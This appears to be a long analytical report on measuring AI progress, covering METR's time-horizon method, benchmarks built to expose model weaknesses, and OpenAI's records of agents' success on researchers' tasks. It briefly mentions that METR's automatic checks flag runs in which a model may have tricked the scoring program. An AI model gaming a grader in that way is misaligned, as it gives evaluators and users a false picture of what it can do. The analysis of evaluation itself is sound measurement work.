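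The computer-use figure is rough. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, the main benchmark in that field, so it had to assume that success falls with task length as steeply as it does in software. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests a narrow problem with perception and tools. Yet models also had short horizons on WebArena, where they could read the page's underlying structure. For video, METR couldn't calculate a meaningful horizon because models did nearly as well on long videos as on short ones.

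METR also notes that its benchmarks barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The comparison therefore shows that two-year lags exist, but not how common they are.

No later comparison seems to have replaced the 2025 one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it tests new models, still refers readers to the 2025 results, and the November 2026 survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* still quotes the 40-to-100-fold gap. Both sides of the comparison would be hard to update. METR warns that its software measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, a length the best models had reached by May 2026.

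Computer use has improved a great deal. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, the best systems of 2025 completed a little over 40% of OSWorld's tasks, compared with about 73% for people, who took a median of about 112 seconds per task. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark with much longer tasks, although that score includes credit for partly finished ones. It also scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place on a screen, so inaccurate clicking is probably a much smaller problem now.

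These scores don't convert neatly into a time horizon. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that 76.3% of the tasks that were hard for people were also hard for the agents it tested, but so were 44.4% of the tasks that were easy for people. Longer tasks took agents more steps, but success also depended on what the agents had to see and click. The 40-to-100-fold gap describes early 2025, and nobody has a comparable figure for late 2026.

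Physical tasks probably lag further. In January 2026, a researcher at METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, while the best horizon on software tasks was nearly five hours. The gap is more than 100-fold, though coffee is only one task and several newer Claude models have come out since.

### What happened to the weak spots

The largest improvement came in mathematics, which developers were certainly training for. FrontierMath's Tier 4 contains research-level problems that can take a specialist days, and a program checks the answers. In July 2025, the best model solved 6.3% of them (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%.

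The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 revision corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. The faulty problems would have lowered the earlier score, but not by much. That score of 6.3% represents three correct answers, and three out of the roughly 30 sound problems would be about 10%.

The next table sets this beside four tests that were less obvious targets for training.

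| Test | Earlier result | Latest result | Human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | No comparable score |
| SimpleBench, everyday trick questions | About half the human level (autumn 2024) | 86.6% (September 2026) | 83.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (September 2026) | 100% |
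| ClockBench, analogue clocks | 13.3% (September 2025) | 50.1% (early 2026) | About 90% |
| Metaculus, points per question against professionals | −20.03 (spring 2025) | −0.26 (summer 2026) | 0 |

In June 2026, the best model still scored just below humans on SimpleBench, whose questions involve things like ice melting in a frying pan. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, according to Tabbit's summary of the leaderboard. Their three-point lead is weak evidence that they have passed humans, because the human score comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each and has a margin of error of about five points either way.

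ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with a standard set-up, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. Nearly all of Astra's shortfall with the standard set-up therefore came from how the surrounding software handled memory. OpenAI lists a score of 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It mentions special settings only for Astra, so 62.7% may be the fairer figure to compare with Sol's.

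Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels when it ran with the more generous set-up at its highest reasoning setting. ARC Prize calls this a step change, but not proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real work often lacks.

Forecasting changed just as quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reached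 the same conclusion on a second benchmark, which compares models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

On Metaculus, the best bots matched professional forecasters only as a team. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, about as far as the top bots did in 2024.

Clock reading has improved more slowly. When ClockBench appeared in September 2025, five people averaged 89.1% and the best of 11 models scored 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 50.1% for the best model and 90.1% for people. Newer models may well do better. *It's Always 10:10* (2026), a study of clocks in AI-generated pictures, used GPT-6.1 Sol and recent Claude models to report where the hands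 pointed, and accepted their classification of a clock whenever GPT and Claude agreed. Researchers would hardly have relied on the models of 2025 for this, but the study doesn't give us a score to compare with ClockBench's.

Other weaknesses persisted in 2026. In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, Kirgis (2026) found in March that models had become much more accurate but not much more consistent when they repeated a task. In Epoch AI's test, models barely improved with practice at Earthborne Rangers, a long strategic game. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21. All three models predate GPT-6 Astra.

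For weaknesses that have their own well-known benchmark, the gap between models and people has mostly narrowed, and in several cases it has closed, but these weaknesses are a biased sample.

### Tests designed to make models fail

According to Epoch AI, SimpleBench was meant to contain questions that were easy for people but still hard for the models of the time. ClockBench and the ARC puzzles take the same approach. Such tests help find weaknesses, but they exaggerate how uneven models are because they leave out the easy questions that models got right.

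It also exaggerates how fast the weaknesses disappear. Suppose a model faces 1,000 everyday questions. It always gets 700 right, always gets 100 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 200. On a typical run it misses 200 questions, and a benchmark designer collects those, so the model's score on the new benchmark is 0%. If the same model takes the benchmark again, it gets about 50 of the 200 right, because it has an even chance on 100 of them. Its score rises to 25% without any improvement in the model. An equally capable model from another developer would probably score even higher, since its weaknesses would be different.

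Real designers take more care than this, and this kind of effect could not raise Tier 4 scores from 6% to 98%. But it could explain much of a smaller change in a benchmark's first months.

Benchmark designers also choose fields where they expect progress. METR's researcher says the group, like most benchmark developers, mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. A benchmark for a weakness that looks likely to last ten years would be dull because every model would score zero, so the published record probably contains too few lasting weaknesses.

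### General ability or new targets?

Rising general ability may have narrowed the gap by improving models' weak areas too. Alternatively, developers may have narrowed it by training away specific weaknesses after they were published. Under the first explanation, unpublished weaknesses would also be shrinking, but under the second, they could remain as large as ever while scores on every known weakness improve.

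Clock reading shows that the second process is possible. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever the clock shows, probably because advertisers often photograph watches with their hands in that position. More reasoning doesn't fix this kind of fault. On an older version of ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* leaderboard, GPT-5 Pro scored 11.1%, while the less powerful GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%. One Qwen model scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its "thinking" version.

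Specialised training can fix this weakness, at least partly. In *State Beyond Appearance* (2026), training aimed at dials raised the share of clocks that a 4-billion-parameter model read to within a minute from 16.8% to 67.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model in general, scored 22.0%. A developer could therefore reduce this weakness in a frontier model without improving it at anything else. The result doesn't show whether developers have done so.

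Published weaknesses attract effort. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report that 1,455 teams entered a competition on the second generation of ARC puzzles, and that the best scored 24%. OpenAI now lists a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra, although competition entries and commercial models run under different conditions. In forecasting, Metaculus' *FutureEval* offers bot makers $175,000 a year in prizes. Developers can also use old forecasting questions for training, because forecasts are easy to check once the outcome is known.

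FrontierMath provides some evidence for the first reading. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to many of its problems, so it could in principle have trained on them. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference isn't statistically significant, but memorising would have produced a difference in the opposite direction. Anthropic doesn't have that access, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the revised version of the benchmark. Models have clearly become much better at research-level mathematics as a whole. But mathematics is one targeted domain, so these results are only weak evidence about whether the improvement extends to others.

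OpenAI's results for two successive models are more informative, because they cover many fields at once.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| Reading printed string-quartet music | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| SRE-Bench, reverse engineering of software | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| AutomationBench, professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
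| HealthBench Professional, medicine | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| MedChemBench, medicinal chemistry | 47.4% | 49.3% |
| LifeSciBench, life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

A percentage point doesn't mean the same thing on every test, so the large gains can't be compared with one another. The three small gains still stand out, because scores in medicine and biology hardly rose even though they were far below 100% and OpenAI describes this generation as a major advance. OpenAI also says it gave Astra targeted training for professional environments, where the gain was large. This pattern fits the second reading better, but errors in the answer keys could also explain the small gains. Such errors can put the highest achievable score well below 100%, and 42% of FrontierMath's problems turned out to need fixing.

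The evidence from forecasting is mixed. Metaculus runs its own bots, which pair an ordinary model with a news-search service. The best-placed of these bots listed in *AI forecasting in 2026* would have come 37th of 51 in summer 2025, 23rd of 42 that autumn and 33rd of 54 in spring 2026, when ranked among people who forecast on most of the questions in Metaculus's main tournament. The elite bots improved much more against the professionals over the same period, which suggests that clever engineering accounts for some of their progress. But the spring entry used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was no longer among the best models by then.

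Better data would settle much of this. For example, researchers could write 400 questions about reading dials, publish half and keep the rest secret. If later models gain 40 points on the published half and 35 on the secret half, a little of the gain comes from published questions leaking into training, and most of it is real skill with dials. The secret half can't show where that skill came from, because a model trained on thousands of artificial clock images would improve on both halves.

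To tell whether general ability or targeted training caused the improvement on dials, researchers need to track a second weakness that starts out equally severe and never publicise it. If it also improves by about 30 points, general ability is the likely cause; if it improves by only five, developers probably trained for dials. Epoch AI's secret game puzzles, on which models have improved, are the closest to such a test, but one set of puzzles with definite solutions can't represent weaknesses in law, nursing or management. Developers could answer the question faster by publishing which skills they trained for and when.

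## Timed task suites: the time-horizon trend as a test case

METR's time-horizon chart is probably the best-known capability trend line. Nearly all its tasks are software tasks that a program can score, so if targeted training distorts trend lines, it should visibly distort this one. METR also publishes its data, and outsiders have redone most of the calculation.

### How METR computes a time horizon

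The suite that METR used for most of 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical examples. The tasks take a person up to about 30 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

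METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. About four people typically attempt each task. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, it relied on an expert's estimate. The people METR hires have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer, and less for someone who already knows the code.

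The model then attempts the same tasks, using software that gives it tools and passes back the results. METR first adjusts this software on a small, separate set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Automatic checks flag runs in which the model may have tricked the scoring program, and human reviewers decide how to handle them.

METR now has a human time and a set of passes and failures for every task. It fits a logistic curve, which assumes that the chance of success *p* falls smoothly as the human time *t* increases:

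$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\,\log_2 t$$

The model's general strength is α, and β sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. At the 50% horizon *h*<sub>50</sub>, the left-hand side is zero. At the 80% horizon it is log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. So

$$\log_2 h_{50} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}, \qquad \log_2 h_{80} = \frac{\alpha - 1.39}{\beta}$$

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Suppose that β is 0.7. Then α is 0.7 × log<sub>2</sub> 137 ≈ 4.97, and the curve predicts that GPT-5 will pass 82% of half-hour tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 35 minutes, a quarter of the 50% one. (The slope is an assumption for the sake of the example, so METR's own 80% figure will differ.)

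A 50% horizon reflects what share of tasks of that length a model can do, more than how often it fails at tasks it can do. It doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and varied on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that, across all the models, repeated attempts at the same task all had the same result 83% of the time.

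METR fits the trend line in a second, separate step, by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and drawing a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. In the original March 2025 paper, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the 1.1 suite, the more recent doubling time is about four months, according to Jonas Moss's February 2026 post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The curve-fitting step doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't force later models to have longer horizons.

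### The charge: 14 tasks, on topics everyone could read

In December 2025 the LessWrong writer shash42 published *How to game the METR plot*. During 2025 the best models' time horizons had risen through the range from one to four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of that length. Most came from HCAST, a collection whose paper describes every task and how long it takes. A large share of the tasks in that range were machine-learning engineering tasks or cybersecurity contests in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. OpenAI had said publicly that it was training its Codex models for those abilities.

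A developer that wanted a longer horizon could therefore buy practice tasks on the same topics. But a developer that only wanted to sell a better coding assistant would buy many of the same tasks, and shash42 thought this motive was more likely. Even without any cheating, the trend is unlikely to hold for other kinds of work if METR's tasks match what developers are training for anyway.

With so few tasks, a single gap in a model's training can also change its estimated time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed roughly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, yet METR gave it a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspected that Anthropic had held back on training for them because the skill is dangerous if misused. If that guess is right, a safety decision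 about one field lowered a number that many readers took as a measure of general ability.

METR had never presented the figures as precise. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

The post also made a statistical objection: shash42 could reproduce the same exponential trend using only each model's overall accuracy and an assumed slope of 0.7, without looking at which tasks the model had passed. On this view, the logistic curve produced the exponential almost automatically.

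A steady rise in scores can produce exponential growth in time horizons. Suppose a suite's tasks are spread evenly over 16 doublings of length, from one second to about 18 hours, so that each doubling contains about 6% of the tasks. A model that passes every task up to some length and fails everything longer will double its horizon whenever its score rises by about 6 percentage points. The real numbers look similar. One reader who replied to the post put the overall scores of o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 66%, 70% and 75%. Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. The reader doubted that Opus 4.5 was three times as capable as o3 in any ordinary sense.

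### What METR's staff defended and what they conceded

A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the logistic curve wasn't responsible for the exponential trend. The employee had instead fitted a deliberately crude straight line to each model's results, and the horizons still grew exponentially, though with enormous error bars. Another reader assumed no fixed curve and estimated success at each task length using only tasks of similar length. The intervals widened, but the overall trend stayed much the same.

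The employee's explanation was that METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, models' scores have risen at a roughly constant rate, and models consistently do worse on longer tasks. Of these, METR chose only the spread of the tasks. The chart would have looked different if scores had stalled for half a year, or if models had failed short and long tasks equally often. shash42 accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter, but called the overlap between METR's topics and developers' priorities the riskier problem.

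One of the original METR paper's authors agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was one of the main reasons people overrate time horizons.

METR compared several fields and found exponential growth on other benchmarks too. Nathan Witkin, who wrote Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, doesn't think this answers the objection. In a reply to critics published by Transformer, Witkin argues that those benchmarks share METR's faults: their tasks are unrealistic, annotators guessed many of the human times, and developers fine-tune for all of them. If so, the benchmarks could agree because they share the same bias. This is a fair point about mathematics and programming, but a weaker one about self-driving, which had its own much slower trend.

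Another way to look for targeting is to check whether models do best on the kinds of task in the suite that suit training. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* examined METR's records of AI attempts to find what makes some tasks unusually easy for models, but none of its hypotheses got much support. The post attributes this mostly to its own methods and the dataset, which seems right. A program scores every task in the suite, so the suite can't show how models do on tasks that no program can score.

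### Anything a program can grade, a developer can train on

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, described its limitations in a note for METR. The most important one for trend lines comes from automatic grading. METR makes over a thousand runs to test one model, so it needs programs to score them. But any task that a program can score can also serve as an RL environment, and developers train models heavily in such environments. To avoid any overstatement of real-world performance, METR would have to make its gradable tasks more realistic than the developers' training tasks. Kwa calls this hard, and METR's budget is tiny compared with what developers spend on environments.

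This problem is more fundamental than the small sample of 14 tasks. Adding tasks would fix the sample size, and keeping tasks secret, as METR already does with some, prevents a model from memorising answers. But a developer could still train on thousands of tasks of the same kind without ever having seen METR's.

METR has some evidence of how much automatic scoring overstates models' abilities. In the original paper, agents did worse on "messier" tasks, which have more of the complications of ordinary work. In later work, their success rate fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. Most of METR's tasks are also self-contained and need no knowledge of an existing project, whereas projects that last for months usually require working with other people. None of the tasks involve interacting with a person over several turns.

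Kwa also points out that a horizon in hours isn't the length of time an AI can work alone, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people. A manager can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon either, because some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, almost none of them faulty, and the whole 1.1 suite has fewer than 300 tasks.

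Human time doesn't always predict AI success, either. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, although price should be a fair proxy for hours of work. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak link between human time and AI success across a broad range of work tasks. Outside software, then, a time horizon may be a poor summary of AI capability whether or not developers have trained for the tasks.

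Kwa still stands by the long-run slope, which he puts at one doubling every six to seven months. The tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings, so it would take large errors in the estimated lengths to change the slope much. If METR had overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, and the error shrank steadily to zero for the shortest, the true range would be about 12 doublings instead of 13, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer.

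Recent progress is much easier to misjudge. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, pointed out that the human times for most of the longer tasks are estimates, and models progressed through those tasks during 2025. If the horizon seems to double three times in a year, the same twofold error would account for a third of that year's apparent progress.

### Two reanalyses of METR's data

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve *f* that can bend but never slope downwards:

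$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\,f(\log_2 t)$$

All 26 models share the same *f*, but each has its own α. In the fuller version, each task also has its own difficulty, estimated from which models passed it, and human time predicts that difficulty only on average.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For the models in the data, a task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures.

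The correction mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curves almost coincide. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's ability α directly, without converting it into minutes, and rescaled it, the result matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may track ability on METR's tasks more accurately than it tracks the length of task a model can do.

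That is reassuring about the statistics, but it does not answer the targeting objection. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent the ability people care about, and they check only the analysis that follows from that assumption. They also warn that difficulty may not keep rising steadily for tasks longer than a day. If it were nearly flat between one day and one week, a slightly better model could jump from a one-day to a one-week horizon.

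The other reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026), carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. METR treats each time as exact, although it may rest on a few attempts or on an estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because giving up after three hours is evidence that the task takes longer than three hours. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

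There is a simple reason why the doubling time holds up. If every human time is wrong by the same factor *c*, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, and

$$\log_2(c\,h) = \log_2 c + \log_2 h$$

Only an error that depends on task length can change the slope of the trend line. Any other error moves the whole line up or down. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which can't be ruled out from the public data. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the times for easy tasks, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one. Targeted post-training would have the opposite effect, making the published trend too steep.

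Small choices in the analysis matter more as models approach the top of the suite. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a curve-fitting mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. Forecasts are even less certain than these estimates. Moss found that four different curves fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

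### November 2026: longer tasks and tests of judgement

The old suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR relied on five demanding tasks instead when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. They included a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and a test of conceptual reasoning built on arguments that people had rated (METR, 2026).

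A larger update followed on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. They also note in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite.

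The exponential trend continued on the tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Earlier data allow a rough check. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Doubling every four months would bring that to about 27 hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. A 40-hour week is somewhat longer. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 was so wide that the same calculation gives anything from 10 to 116 hours, so this is a weak test of whether the trend continued.

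The new figure also depends more on guesswork because, as Faisal notes, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Measuring them would mean paying several professionals to spend a week or more on each of many tasks, which would be very expensive. If METR's experts overestimate how long the longest tasks take by a factor of two, the error adds 3.6 months of progress that didn't happen. There could also be a flat stretch among tasks of several days, like the one Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

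METR also tested work that no program can score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged their quality. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal gives a more favourable detail, quoting METR's verdict that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar".

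The two reports are compatible. Faisal also writes that METR found none of the designs good enough to use. A design can be barely competent and still not be worth an expert's time to carry out. Faisal doesn't explain what standard METR applied, so "borderline" shows that models improved over the year but not how close they are to being useful.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task probably used the same collection of rated arguments that METR had used for Opus 5.5. It is interesting because it tests judgement separately from writing, since the model has to recognise a good argument and gets no credit for fluent prose.

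Newsroom America reports that Kapoor, who had already described a growing gap between verifiable and open-ended work, welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised by the results. Two kinds of task are too few to measure a rate of improvement, and both are close to METR's own work. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, told MIT Technology Review that tasks requiring a lot of judgement are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

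### How much of the trend could targeting explain?

A model that succeeds on METR's tasks after training on similar ones really can do them, and can probably do similar jobs for a paying customer. The trend is misleading only when someone applies it to work that developers haven't trained for.

Let *K* be the ratio between a model's horizon on METR's tasks and its horizon on software tasks that nobody has trained for. If *K* is constant, the horizons on METR's chart are all off by the same factor, so the chart still gives the right doubling time, even if *K* is 50. The measured doubling time is too short only if *K* is growing over time.

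A doubling every seven months, the older pace, is about 1.7 doublings a year, and a doubling every 3.6 months is about 3.3. If ability on untrained tasks has kept to the older pace, targeting has to account for the other 1.6 doublings, so *K* must roughly triple every year and reach about nine after two years. That value is large but not absurd, because the gap between software and computer use, though partly a matter of perception, was already larger in 2025.

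The exponential growth from 2019 until 2024 is the part of the trend that is hardest to attribute to targeted post-training. Developers made most of their progress in those years through pretraining, and models had little training on automatically graded tasks of several hours. The growth also doesn't depend on exact figures for the earliest models. Kwa notes that the slope changes little whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

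The acceleration since 2024 is much easier to attribute to targeted post-training, because it coincided with reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. *METR Time Horizons* put progress on the 1.1 suite at about tenfold a year and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. By Lambert's account that point has passed, since reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining. Yet the pace reported in November 2026 was still one doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. Either the slowdown is late or something besides the initial scale-up of reinforcement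 learning is driving the trend. Better pretraining and more efficient algorithms are obvious candidates, and both would also raise ability on tasks the models weren't trained on.

The recent doubling time is therefore decent evidence for forecasts about software and machine-learning work with clear goals, while any one model's time horizon in hours is much weaker evidence. There is no doubling time for judgement. Going from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year could be fast or slow progress, because nobody knows how much ability lies between the two grades.

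Measuring *K* directly would take a second suite of software tasks, timed by the same kind of people but unlike anything in developers' environments. Developers can most easily imitate tasks that a program can score, so people would have to grade much of the work by hand, as METR's researchers did with the evaluation designs. At six runs per task, even 100 tasks would mean reading 600 pieces of work for every model, some of which would take a person a week to produce.

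## Records of real work: do benchmark gains appear on the job?

Nobody has built a suite of software tasks unlike anything in developers' training environments, but the work that AI companies' staff hand to AI agents comes close, and the companies keep records of it. Staff don't choose these tasks on the basis that a program can score them. OpenAI and Google published such records in autumn 2026, and their agents did far worse than expected from METR's trend line. On paid freelance projects, meanwhile, the best agent's success rate rose about sixteenfold in 13 months.

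### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates how often coding agents finish a researcher's task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) groups the results by how long the tasks would take a person.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
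|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The 25% is surprisingly low, because developers have trained models hardest on programming. Serving code has to run fast and fit into a company's private software, so passing tests is probably only part of the job. The monitoring tasks may also have been shorter.

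In the TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) turned the 25% into a 75% failure rate. That goes too far, because the 75% includes any task an agent finished after a researcher stepped in.

OpenAI had explained its general method in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. As a proxy for difficulty, OpenAI estimated how long a person would take, without timing anyone doing the same work. It updated the method for the November comparison, so the September and November figures don't form one series.

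The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 35 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. Leaving out uncertain cases also skews the record towards work that is easy to check, the same bias that affects benchmarks.

In the six months before the September post, agents needed at least one intervention from a researcher on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. OpenAI announced in the same post that it had built an "automated research intern", able to handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its definition allows for human direction, so work done with such help counts.

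### When people delegate differently

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, which would change the overall success rate even if the agents stayed the same. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks. A team that delegates one monitoring task for every four serving-code tasks will record an overall success rate of 36%. If it later delegates equal numbers of each, it will record 52%.

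With enough data, OpenAI could separate the two effects. If *w<sub>k</sub>* is the share of delegated tasks that are of kind *k*, and *s<sub>k</sub>* is the success rate on that kind, then

$$S_{\text{Oct}} - S_{\text{Mar}} = \sum_k w_k^{\text{Mar}}\big(s_k^{\text{Oct}} - s_k^{\text{Mar}}\big) + \sum_k \big(w_k^{\text{Oct}} - w_k^{\text{Mar}}\big)\,s_k^{\text{Oct}}$$

The first sum is the improvement on a fixed mix of tasks, and the second is the effect of the changing mix. This split would still miss changes in the mix of tasks within a category, such as researchers learning which serving-code tasks to keep for themselves.

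It isn't clear whether this bias makes the figures overstate or understate the agents' improvement. According to the September post, monitoring was one of the uses that grew most between January and August. Agents are best at monitoring, so a shift towards it would exaggerate their improvement. But researchers also began to delegate longer and more high-level tasks. If they gave agents harder work because they had come to trust them more, the figures would understate the improvement.

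OpenAI also has evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell. Agents were evidently answering questions that researchers used to ask colleagues.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that people OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". The interviewees credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents can clearly be very valuable even to people who don't trust their judgement. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of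 their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark trends

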